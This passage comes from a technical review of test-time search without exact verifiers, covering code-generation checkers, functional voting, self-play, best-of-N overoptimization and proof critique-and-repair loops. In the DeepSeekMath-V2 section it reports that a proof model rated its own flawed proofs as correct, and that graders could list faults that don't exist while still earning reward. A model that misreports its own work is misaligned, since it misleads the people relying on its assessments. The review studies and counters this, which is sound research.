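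Rejecting correct programs also lowers the ceiling. If the 75% checker also rejected 30% of correct programs, its ceiling would fall from 31% to 24%. This does the most harm when there are few candidates. In Iyengar's data on real software bugs, filtering with a language-model judge lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one patch per bug.

### The problems and the checkers

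Yoshiyama and colleagues sampled 512 programs from Qwen3-8B for each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems published after the model's training data ended. They kept the 28 problems that the model solved at least once but less than 70% of the time. Its success rate was between 11% and 69% on 19 of these and between 0.2% and 6% on the other nine.

| Checker | Average number of tests per problem |
|---|---|
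| Accepts everything | 0 |
| Rejects about 25% of wrong programs | 1.3 |
| Rejects about 50% | 1.5 |
| Rejects about 75% | 1.5 |
| Public tests | 2.9 |
| Private tests | 37.5 |
| Public and private tests | 40.4 |

For each of the three artificial checkers, the researchers searched for a set of tests that rejected about the target share of wrong programs. They needed the full test suite for this, so the procedure works for an experiment but not for a new problem without tests.

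Each method submits eight programs per problem. The checker discards the ones it rejects, and the score is the share of the remaining programs that pass the full suite. When the checker accepts everything, this is the average accuracy of the eight programs. When the checker is the full suite, the score is 100% if any of the eight is correct and 0% if none is, so the average over problems equals pass@8.

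For plain sampling, the difference between these two extremes is therefore the selection gap for eight candidates. The paper lists the model's success rate on each problem, so one can estimate this gap with the formula above. Plain sampling should score about 27% with no checker, 47% with a checker that rejects 75% of wrong programs, and 66% with the full suite. On these problems, a perfect checker therefore adds about 39 points, and the weaker checker adds about half as much.

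### Three methods that work on the target problem

Rejection sampling, the simplest method in the comparison, draws eight programs from the unmodified model and discards those that the checker rejects.

The second method, ACE, changes the prompt. The model writes a program, which the checker accepts or rejects. Given a second prompt, the model diagnoses the attempt. Given a third, it turns the diagnoses into edits to a "playbook" of advice, which goes into the prompt for later attempts. The researchers ran up to 15 cycles for each problem. If the checker accepts every program, ACE has no feedback to diagnose and can't improve on the original model.

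The third, functional majority voting, compares what programs do instead of how they look. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, run every candidate on the same test inputs, discard any that crash or take too long, and count how often each remaining program's outputs match those of the others:

S(c_i) = Σ_{j ≠ i} Σ_k [ o_{i,k} = o_{j,k} ],

where o_{i,k} is the output of program i on input k, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. The program with the highest score wins.

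Suppose four programs give the outputs (5, 8, 0), (5, 8, 1), (5, 7, 0) and (4, 6, 2) on three inputs. No two programs match on all three outputs, so a vote that requires exact matches would be a four-way tie. If each program instead scores a point for every output it shares with another program, the first scores 4 because it shares two outputs with the second and two with the third. The second and third score 3 each and the last scores 0, so the first program wins.

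With 64 candidates from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, this method solved 41.2% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 30.8% for a single sample and a pass@64 of 48.9%. It closed more than half of the selection gap without calling a judge. With the "Thinking" version of the model, it did about as well as GenCluster or better. GenCluster also groups programs by behaviour, but has a language model compare the groups in a tournament. It scored 52.7%, compared with 37.7% for a single sample.

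Launer and colleagues took the inputs from the benchmark's own tests, without the correct outputs, so that input quality would not affect the comparison. Someone with a new problem would have to get inputs elsewhere. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) has a language model write them, and returns no program if the largest group of programs that behave identically is too small. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) uses fuzzing, a standard software-testing technique that generates inputs automatically.

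*Semantic Voting* (2026) also uses crashes to compare programs. It groups programs only if they behave identically on every input, including the type of any error they raise. It returns the shortest program from the largest group that runs without errors, or from the largest group overall if every group has errors.

### Training on invented problems

Test-Time Self-Play, the fourth method, trains the model before it attempts the target problem. It adds two small sets of weights to the same frozen Qwen3-8B. One set makes the model a proposer, which invents practice problems, and the other makes it a solver, which attempts them.

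One training step goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads the target problem and a few earlier practice problems with their success rates. It suggests a new problem and writes a program that solves it.
2. The model rewrites the problem statement to fit what the program does, and adds test inputs.
3. A Python interpreter runs the program on those inputs. Its outputs become the correct answers.
4. The solver attempts 16 new practice problems and 32 older ones, eight times each. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.
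5. Reinforcement learning updates both sets of weights.

The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|r − ½|, where r is the solver's success rate on the new problem. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer earns 1 when four succeed, ½ when two succeed, and nothing when all or none succeed. This encourages practice problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. The proposer loses half a point for an invalid problem, such as one whose program crashes.

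In one example, the target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers from the list that includes it. The first practice problem is to find the largest number that divides at least K entries in the list. The next is to count how many entries each possible divisor divides. The last is to find each entry's largest divisor that divides at least K entries, which is the target problem in a more helpful form.

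The checker for the practice problems is nearly exact, because the program that defines the answers exists before the final problem statement. The search never checks a solution to the target problem, so the method counts as verifier-free by the definition used here. Unlike the other methods, it needs an interpreter and changes the model's weights. It also uses a lot of compute, because the solver writes 384 programs at each step and a full run takes 50 steps for a single target problem.

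### What the checkers changed

Test-Time Self-Play scored highest with each of the seven checkers. Its score stayed about the same across checkers, while the other three methods did worse as the checker weakened. With no checker, it raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points.

The score measures average accuracy at one end of the scale and pass@8 at the other, so the flat line shows that the two are close. The eight programs for a given problem must therefore be mostly right or mostly wrong together, which gives a checker little to select. Training has closed the selection gap by making the model more consistent, but had much less effect on which problems the model could solve at all. On the 19 easier problems, self-play's lead over plain sampling was large without a checker but small with a strong one.

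Training barely improved results with any checker on the nine hardest problems, which the model solved less than 6% of the time. With the strongest checkers, training did slightly worse than plain sampling, which occasionally produced a correct program for the checker to find. When the model can hardly ever solve a problem, the practice problems apparently don't teach it what it is missing.

Voting did slightly better than self-play on problems where the correct behaviour was the most common one, which the paper lists as ten of the 28. If voting picks the most common behaviour, it can't solve many more than ten problems (36%), however many programs the model writes. On one problem, 30% of the programs were correct, but a larger group shared one wrong behaviour. Self-play did better than voting on problems where the correct behaviour was the second most common. Where the correct behaviour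 ranked third or lower, voting failed, while self-play still solved some of the problems.

Voting used the inputs of the private tests even in the condition with no checker. A verifier-free search wouldn't have those inputs, so this gave voting an advantage, but self-play still beat it. Another detail favours self-play and ACE. When a checker rejects all eight programs, plain sampling scores zero, while self-play and ACE keep their score from an earlier stage of the run. This could inflate their results when the checker is strong, but it can't affect the 35-point gain, because a checker that accepts everything never rejects all eight programs.

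The comparison also doesn't equalise compute. Most of self-play's improvement came in the first ten steps, but even those required about 3,800 practice attempts plus the training updates. More samples wouldn't have helped plain sampling without a checker, and would have helped voting only up to its limit. A fairer comparison might be with Recursive Self-Aggregation, which could use the same compute to merge programs for the target problem.

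Another way to train without a checker is to reward the model for agreeing with the vote. Launer and colleagues tried this on LiveCodeBench. Training raised the accuracy of a single sample from 30.8% to 36.9% but lowered pass@64 from 48.9% to 45.0%. Voting with the trained model was no more accurate than voting with the original, so training had mostly given single answers the gain in accuracy that voting already provided. The researchers say there was no further improvement because the model's programs often agree on a wrong behaviour, which the training then rewards.

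### Tests that the model writes itself

If a problem has no tests, a model can write some. Unlike voting, this requires the model to predict the correct outputs as well as choose the inputs.

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, compared the model's own tests with ready-made ones. They sampled 50 programs per task from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B compressed to 4 bits. To choose a program using the model's tests, they used CodeT, which looks for groups of programs that behave consistently and agree with many of the tests. The method can therefore tolerate some wrong tests.

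| Benchmark | Single sample | 50 samples, model-written tests | 50 samples, visible benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

The model's own tests helped on every benchmark. They produced more than three quarters of the gain from public tests on LiveCodeBench, but only a third on BigCodeBench. Part of this difference may come from the tests used for comparison. LiveCodeBench's public tests are a few worked examples, but BigCodeBench has no public tests, so the researchers split its full suite and made one part visible. The visible part may be more thorough than the tests a user would normally have.

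Galanti and colleagues also measured where the remaining errors came from, using 500 programs per task. Some tasks had no correct program, including 57% of those in LiveCodeBench, and better testing could not fix these. On other tasks, a correct and a wrong program passed exactly the same tests, so CodeT could not use the results to choose between them. This lowered the score by 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and was the main problem on BigCodeBench. Sometimes the tests distinguished the programs but CodeT chose the wrong one, which lowered the score by another 4.3 to 7.7 points. Better tests would therefore help more than a better way of counting their results.

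The tests miss mistakes partly because the model may misunderstand the task in the same way when it writes the program and when it writes the tests. *Verification Trap* (2026) demonstrates this by inserting a false premise into programming tasks. The test-writing model then included fewer unsorted lists in its inputs, although these would have exposed programs that relied on the premise.

### Stronger models and cheaper mistakes

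The share of wrong programs that a checker lets through depends on the model that writes the programs as well as on the checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original tests of two simple programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker, and much larger test suites to decide which programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Some models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of samples.

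Iyengar's HumanEval finding looks like the opposite, but it measures something different. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. If the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 85%, then 78% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's. The strong model's percentage is higher because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass.

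Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm from a wrong program that passes, such as a hidden bug in deployed software. They gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 for returning nothing, and a fixed penalty for a wrong program that passed. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they tested, even if computation was free.

This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems get an accepted program within the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it is correct more than 80% of the time. Without such a penalty, more sampling eventually stops raising accuracy in this model but never lowers it.

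Stroebl and colleagues assumed in their analysis that the checker never rejects a correct program and that people wrote the tests. They left model-written tests as an open question, and suggested that such tests could make the results worse by rejecting correct programs.

Taking a majority vote among several judges doesn't always raise the ceiling either. It helps only if it increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. With eight language models as judges, Iyengar found that going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance rate on MATH-500 from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, a factor of 1.03, and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, a factor of 1.05, so the extra verdicts didn't help. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA's science questions, nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers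 by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

### When a larger N makes the answer worse

Best-of-N with a numerical score can become less accurate as N grows because it always returns the highest-scoring candidate, whereas a checker that gives only a yes or no can't cause this decline.

Suppose a score is very accurate on average, but one candidate in 1,000 is wrong and still gets a perfect score, higher than any correct candidate. A search that selects the highest-scoring candidate will return a wrong one whenever its samples include such a case. The chance of this is 1% with ten samples, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000.

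Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general bound. Let ε² be the average squared error of the score on the model's typical candidates, with true quality measured from 0 to 1. If N is large enough, the gap between best-of-N and an ideal way of answering is at most about

C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²).

C measures how far the ideal is from what the model usually writes. If the ideal is to return a correct solution every time and the model writes one with probability p, C is 1/p. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good candidate, but the second term grows because the pool is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The best N balances the two terms, and it is hard to find without knowing the score's error.

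This is a worst-case result. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does get this much worse on some problems, but many scores have smaller errors at the top of their range than the bound allows. They also observed the effect on grade-school mathematics with a trained scoring model, where accuracy rose with N at first and then fell.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, picks a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the highest score. If the score is only rarely far too high, a candidate it overrates is therefore unlikely to be picked, even from a huge pool. For a fixed setting of the method, its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. The best setting still depends on the error of the score, which a user without a checker doesn't know.

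A reply, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), argues that the case against best-of-N "may be overstated". Simple best-of-N does much better in theory when measured by how often its answer beats another method's, instead of by average quality. But errors from overrated candidates still grow with N.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (October 2026) described the conditions for a decline more precisely. With many samples, only the highest scores matter, so the result depends on whether correct or wrong candidates are more common at those scores. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates, and both groups' scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct candidates and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. In a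 random pair of one correct and one wrong candidate, the correct one scores higher 67% of the time. But only about 6% of the candidates that score above 4 are correct.

Kong and colleagues' results with token confidence on hard programming problems fit this explanation. The tail-competition paper also gives a way to estimate, from the scores alone, the risk of sampling too much, though it works best when the scores of correct and wrong answers form two separate groups.

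### Guarantees without a checker

Despite these limits, *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can get arbitrarily close to 100% accuracy on a problem with no outside checker. The paper analyses a knockout tournament in which the model writes N candidates and compares each pair K times, and the majority winner advances.

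The proof needs two assumptions about the problem. The model must write a correct solution with some probability p_gen above zero. And for every possible pair of a correct and a wrong solution, it must pick the correct one with a probability of at least p_comp, which is above 50%. The chance of a wrong final answer is then at most

(1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K (p_comp − 0.5)²).

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second accounts for the risk that a correct candidate loses one of its matches. With p_gen = 10%, p_comp = 70%, N = 64 and K = 100, the bound is about 0.3%, and the search takes about 6,400 model calls. If p_comp is only 60%, the same number of calls gives a bound of 81%, and K has to rise to 400 to bring the bound back to about 0.3%.

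A correct solution can win this tournament even when a wrong answer is more common, whereas majority voting would pick the wrong answer. More comparisons can keep improving accuracy because each one adds a little independent evidence. Rerunning a fixed test suite only gives the same verdict again.

The second assumption is the weak point because it has to hold for every pair, and many pairs in the ranking-error measurements break it. Chen and colleagues therefore also analyse a league, in which each candidate is compared with several random opponents and the one with the highest average win rate is chosen. The league can work even if the model always gets some pairs wrong, as long as some correct solutions have a higher average win rate than every wrong one. A single unusually persuasive wrong solution still breaks the guarantee.

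*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses "verifier-free" in a different sense from this report, so its result does not rule out the methods discussed here. The paper compares two ways of using data to improve a model. A verifier-free method, as the paper defines it, trains the model to imitate correct solutions from an expert and never uses a reward. A verifier-based method gets rewards for the model's own attempts and uses them in reinforcement learning or search.

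Let H be the number of tokens the model may use per answer and n the amount of training data. In this analysis, imitation can fall short of the best achievable reward by about H/√n, while learning from rewards falls short by about H/n. If the data grows in proportion to H, imitation's shortfall grows like √H and the shortfall from learning from rewards stays roughly constant, so the advantage of learning from rewards grows with the token budget. A solution receives more reward the earlier it reaches the right answer.

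The result depends on two properties of the original model. Its solutions to a problem must vary in reward, which makes them hard to imitate. It must also have a reasonable chance of writing a solution that is better than its average, which gives reinforcement learning better solutions to learn from. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in the models they tested.

The theorem doesn't cover majority voting or Recursive Self-Aggregation, because they use neither expert solutions nor rewards. Test-Time Self-Play would count as verifier-based because its solver learns from rewards, although these rewards come from problems the model invented.

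## Written mathematical proofs: critique, repair and reselection

A computer can run several programs and compare their behaviour even when the right output is unknown. A proof written in ordinary language can't be run, and it usually has no final number to vote on. When it does have one, a faulty argument can still reach the right number. One false step also invalidates the whole proof, because everything that depends on that step is unproven. Such a step can be hard to notice. For example, it is wrong to conclude from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, though it looks natural: 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, only about 45% of its 40-step proofs contain no false step.

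A proof in Lean avoids the problem because a computer checks every step, as in the major AI proofs of 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof within a day, after several independent programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

A search over written proofs has to rely on critiques. A model reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it. The score helps select proofs, and the list of faults can guide a rewrite.

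### Training a grader and a check on the grader

DeepSeek built a search of this kind around a model that it trained to grade proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models rewarded for correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored ½, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scored 0. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a model to write a critique followed by a score. The model's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the model's.

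Under this reward, a grader that gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist, and such a critique would mislead anyone trying to repair the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore used mathematicians' ratings to train a second grader, which they call a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the second grader supplied these ratings, they don't show how far mathematicians would agree.

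Next, the model learned to write proofs, with the grader's score as its reward. When Shao and colleagues prompted it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They therefore also rewarded honest assessment:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

Here, s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives its own proof, and m is the second grader's rating of the self-critique. If m is 1, a fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 when the model scores it as fatally flawed and 0 when the model gives it a perfect score. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

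As the model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the grader needed new training examples. To label them, the grader read each new proof many times, and the second grader checked every critique that reported a fault. Each proof was labelled with its lowest score if enough confirmed critiques supported that score, and with 1 if no reading found a real fault. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. If every reading misses a flaw, the proof is labelled 1, which could teach the grader to keep missing that flaw.

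DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore searches with a learned checker rather than a ground-truth one, which makes it a borderline case of verifier-free search.

### The search

In the final system, a single model writes both the proofs and the critiques.

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and 64 independent critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques in all.
2. The procedure averages the scores for each proof and selects the 64 best proofs.
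3. It pairs each selected proof with eight of its critiques, drawn at random but with priority for those that report faults.
4. For each of these 512 pairs, the model writes an improved proof, and the procedure updates the pool with it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to 16 times. The search stops early if a proof passes all 64 critiques.

This method starts each rewrite from one proof and one critique, whereas Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA) merges several candidates at a time. Most of the computation goes into critiquing proofs. If every new proof also gets 64 critiques, one round requires about 33,000 critiques.

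The stopping rule is strict, but its reliability depends on the grader. If the grader detects a certain flaw in 10% of its readings, a proof with that flaw has a 0.1% chance (0.9^64) of passing all 64. If it detects the flaw in only 1% of readings, the chance is 53%, and if it never detects the flaw, extra readings don't help. The grader must also rarely raise false alarms. If it reported a nonexistent fault in 5% of its critiques, a correct proof would pass only 4% of the time, so the rule is usable only because the training discouraged such reports.

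A long search also gives wrong proofs many chances to pass. Sixteen rounds can produce about 8,000 proofs. If all of them had flaws that the grader detected 10% of the time, the search would almost certainly accept at least one.

Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proof for each contest problem. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of six problems, for 83.3% of the points. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and got partial credit on another, for 73.8%. Both scores are at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

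The proofs of all fully solved problems passed all 64 critiques. On the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This matters to a user who has no mathematician at hand and needs to know when the search has failed. But 24 contest problems are too few to establish how often a wrong proof passes.

Shao and colleagues also tested repeated revision on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The average score rose as they allowed more revisions, up to seven per proof, and rose further when they chose the proof that the model itself scored highest out of 32. The contest marks are stronger evidence, because these proofs were marked by the researchers' own grader, and they had trained the model to score well with it.

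### The same loop without training

A few months earlier, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a similar loop from prompts alone. They ran it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, using a single model for every role in each run.

The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. A second prompt tells it to act as a grader and list problems in a "bug report" without fixing them. The report separates critical errors, such as a false calculation, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. The grader skips steps that depend on a critical error, but when it finds a gap, it assumes the step is true and checks the rest. An optional review removes false complaints from the report, and the model then revises its solution. The procedure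 accepts a solution only if it passes five times, and abandons one that keeps showing serious faults.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO with each of the three models. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests, had previously let each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best. Human judges gave Gemini's choices 31.6% of the points, Grok-4's 21.4% and GPT-5's 38.1%.

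The two sets of results aren't fully comparable. Huang and Yang judged their own solutions, although they published them in full, and their pipeline could repeat a whole run until it accepted a solution. It also first solved two of the problems with hints to try induction on one and analytic geometry on the other. Later runs solved both without hints but used more compute.

MathArena's test of the pipeline is better evidence. At the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it. Those scores would have ranked third and 92nd among 434 human contestants.

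Some of the gain probably comes from extra reasoning rather than from criticism. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and its first attempt almost always used them all. Each later step gave it up to another 32,768. Testing the model when it continues its work without a bug report would show how much the criticism adds.

All three models failed on Problem 6, which asks for the fewest tiles that cover a grid while leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. Gemini's proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares in its rows, but a tile that spans several rows can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another.

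*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reuses this loop, accepting a proof after five passes in a row and ending the run after ten failures in a row. Its model is also trained to repair proofs this way.

### How strict the grader should be

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the errors that Shao and colleagues had not. Their system, which officially entered the 2026 IMO, follows DeepSeekMath-V2's search but uses three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one trained on examples of proofs and critiques, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs.

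The three versions write 384 proofs in the first round. The two specially trained versions then each read every proof eight times, and the search accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 readings. If no proof passes, the models revise up to 16 of the best proofs, for up to eight rounds.

To test this rule, the researchers had three models from other companies grade 300 proofs from a development run. They counted a proof as correct if this jury gave it seven out of seven.

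| Graders | Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained by reinforcement | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained on examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

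The chosen rule suits a search even though it rejects four out of five correct proofs. A correct proof that the grader rejects usually keeps a high average score and the model can revise it, whereas accepting a flawed proof soon ends the search for that problem.

The panel accepted 25 proofs. The jury gave full marks to 23 of them and six points to another. The remaining proof scored zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refuted its answer. All three versions of Nemotron had given this proof full marks in all eight of their readings.

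At the Olympiad itself, official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for gold. The four proofs that the panel had accepted all received full marks. The panel had accepted no proofs for Problems 3 and 6, so the system submitted its best-rated ones, which earned one point each. The Nemotron graders and the outside jury had both put the total at about 32 because they overrated those two proofs. Since models from different companies made the same mistake, the table, which treats the jury's grades as correct, may understate how many wrong proofs get through.

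Adding proofs from a different model helped more than adding proofs from the same one. With the reinforcement-trained version, doubling the first round from 128 to 256 proofs raised the jury's total score on 30 practice problems from 135 to 139 out of a possible 210. Adding 64 proofs from the version trained on examples instead, which took about the same compute, raised it to 159. Revising from several varied proofs at once, which is closer to RSA, did not improve the final result.

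The system generated 2.31 billion tokens and used about 4,800 GPU-hours on the six problems, although about a third of that was enough to find all the proofs it submitted.

Critique can also filter attempts at open research problems, where no official solution exists. *QED* (2026) uses separate agents to write and check proofs, because sharing one context led to circular reasoning. Its checker accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and the researchers found none of the 17 to be wrong. This is encouraging, but even if the 17 were independent cases, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%.

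### Verify-Repair-Reselect

In September 2026, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, applied critique and repair to small pools of programs and short answers. Selection methods usually discard a model's critiques once they have ranked the candidates. Verify-Repair-Reselect (VRR) uses the critiques to write new candidates:

1. Before it sees any candidate, the model lists criteria for a good solution. Some are necessary conditions, such as correct reasoning, and others only break near-ties.
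2. The model judges whether each candidate satisfies or violates each criterion, or whether the evidence leaves this unknown. The procedure ranks the candidates and has the model compare the top two directly, in both orders.
3. If every candidate scores below 0.5, or at least three judgements on necessary conditions are unknown, the search continues. Otherwise, it returns the winner.
4. The model writes three new candidates: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a solution that takes a new approach.
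5. The procedure removes duplicates and unusable replies. The model then judges the remaining new candidates against the original winner, using the same criteria.

A candidate's score is the product of its scores on the necessary conditions, so one low score makes the whole product low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.32, which is low enough to trigger a repair if no other candidate does better. The original winner is kept, and a repair has to beat it to become the answer, which gives some protection against bad repairs.

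Tomihari and Ichikawa tested VRR with two open models, starting from five candidates for each programming problem and three for each reasoning problem. They compared VRR with LLM-as-a-Verifier, which chooses from the same pool without writing anything new. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | +1.33 | +0.95 |
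| HumanEval+ | −0.61 | +0.61 |
| MBPP | +1.32 | −0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.10 | +1.00 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.00 | +4.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.00 | +2.50 |
| MATH-500 | +0.40 | −0.60 |

VRR did better in nine of the 16 settings, equally well in four and worse in three. Most of the differences are small. The losses were one problem each on HumanEval+ and MBPP and three on MATH-500, and Qwen's 2.5-point gain on AMC was also a single problem. Qwen solved seven of 30 AIME problems with either method, so repair brought no net gain there despite ample room for improvement. Tomihari and Ichikawa didn't establish that the differences were statistically significant. The two methods also rank candidates differently, so some of the differences may not come from repair.

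The LiveCodeBench results separate the two effects better. All five of Gemma's first programs were wrong on 117 of the 1,055 problems, and VRR solved 18 of these. Qwen's were all wrong on 215 problems, and VRR solved seven. No method that only selects could have solved any of them. With Gemma, the 18 successes account for VRR's whole gain over LLM-as-a-Verifier, which solved four more of the remaining problems. VRR also returned a wrong program on 18 problems for which the pool contained a correct one, so its total of 938 correct answers equals the pass@5 of the first pool.

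These successes don't prove that the critiques helped. A fresh attempt sometimes succeeds where five others have failed, and one of VRR's three new candidates is close to a fresh attempt. The new candidates could also be up to 8,192 tokens long, twice the limit for the first ones, and new programs had to pass the public tests before the model considered them. A fair control, like the fresh attempts in Farmanfarmaian's experiment on RSA, would be three more ordinary attempts with the same length limit and tests.

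The benchmarks also all have an answer or a test suite, so VRR's value for written proofs is unknown.

### Do models make their answers worse?

Critique and repair can make a model's answers less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers and try again without outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

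Huang and colleagues found that some earlier papers reporting gains from having models revise their answers had used the answer key to decide when to stop. This prevents a model from revising a right answer, and it raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%. Other gains came from feedback prompts that contained instructions missing from the first prompt. Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and majority voting scored 88.2%. They concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

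The result of a revision also depends on how often the first answer is right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − A) × r − A × h,

where A is the initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. At 90% initial accuracy, a model that repairs 27% of its wrong answers gains nothing if it spoils just 3% of its right ones. At 10% initial accuracy, the same rates give a gain of 24 points.

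Zhang tested 29 open models on three benchmarks, including some trained to reason at length. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-benchmark pairs. On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrected 130 wrong answers and made 44 correct ones wrong, a gain of 6.5 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92% accuracy, corrected 27 and made 31 wrong. But Zhang limited its reasoning to 1,024 tokens, which cut off about half of its first attempts, so this result is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it has room to finish.

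Revision helps most when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all answers but made 9.3% wrong, a net gain of only about one percentage point. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with voting over the same number of attempts, an omission that was one of the 2023 paper's main criticisms of earlier work.

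*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports larger benefits. Averaged over several models, self-refinement added 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH. It also raised accuracy on GPQA from 18.6% to 40.7%. Random guessing among that benchmark's usual four options would score 25%, so some of the gain may come from fixing answer format rather than reasoning.

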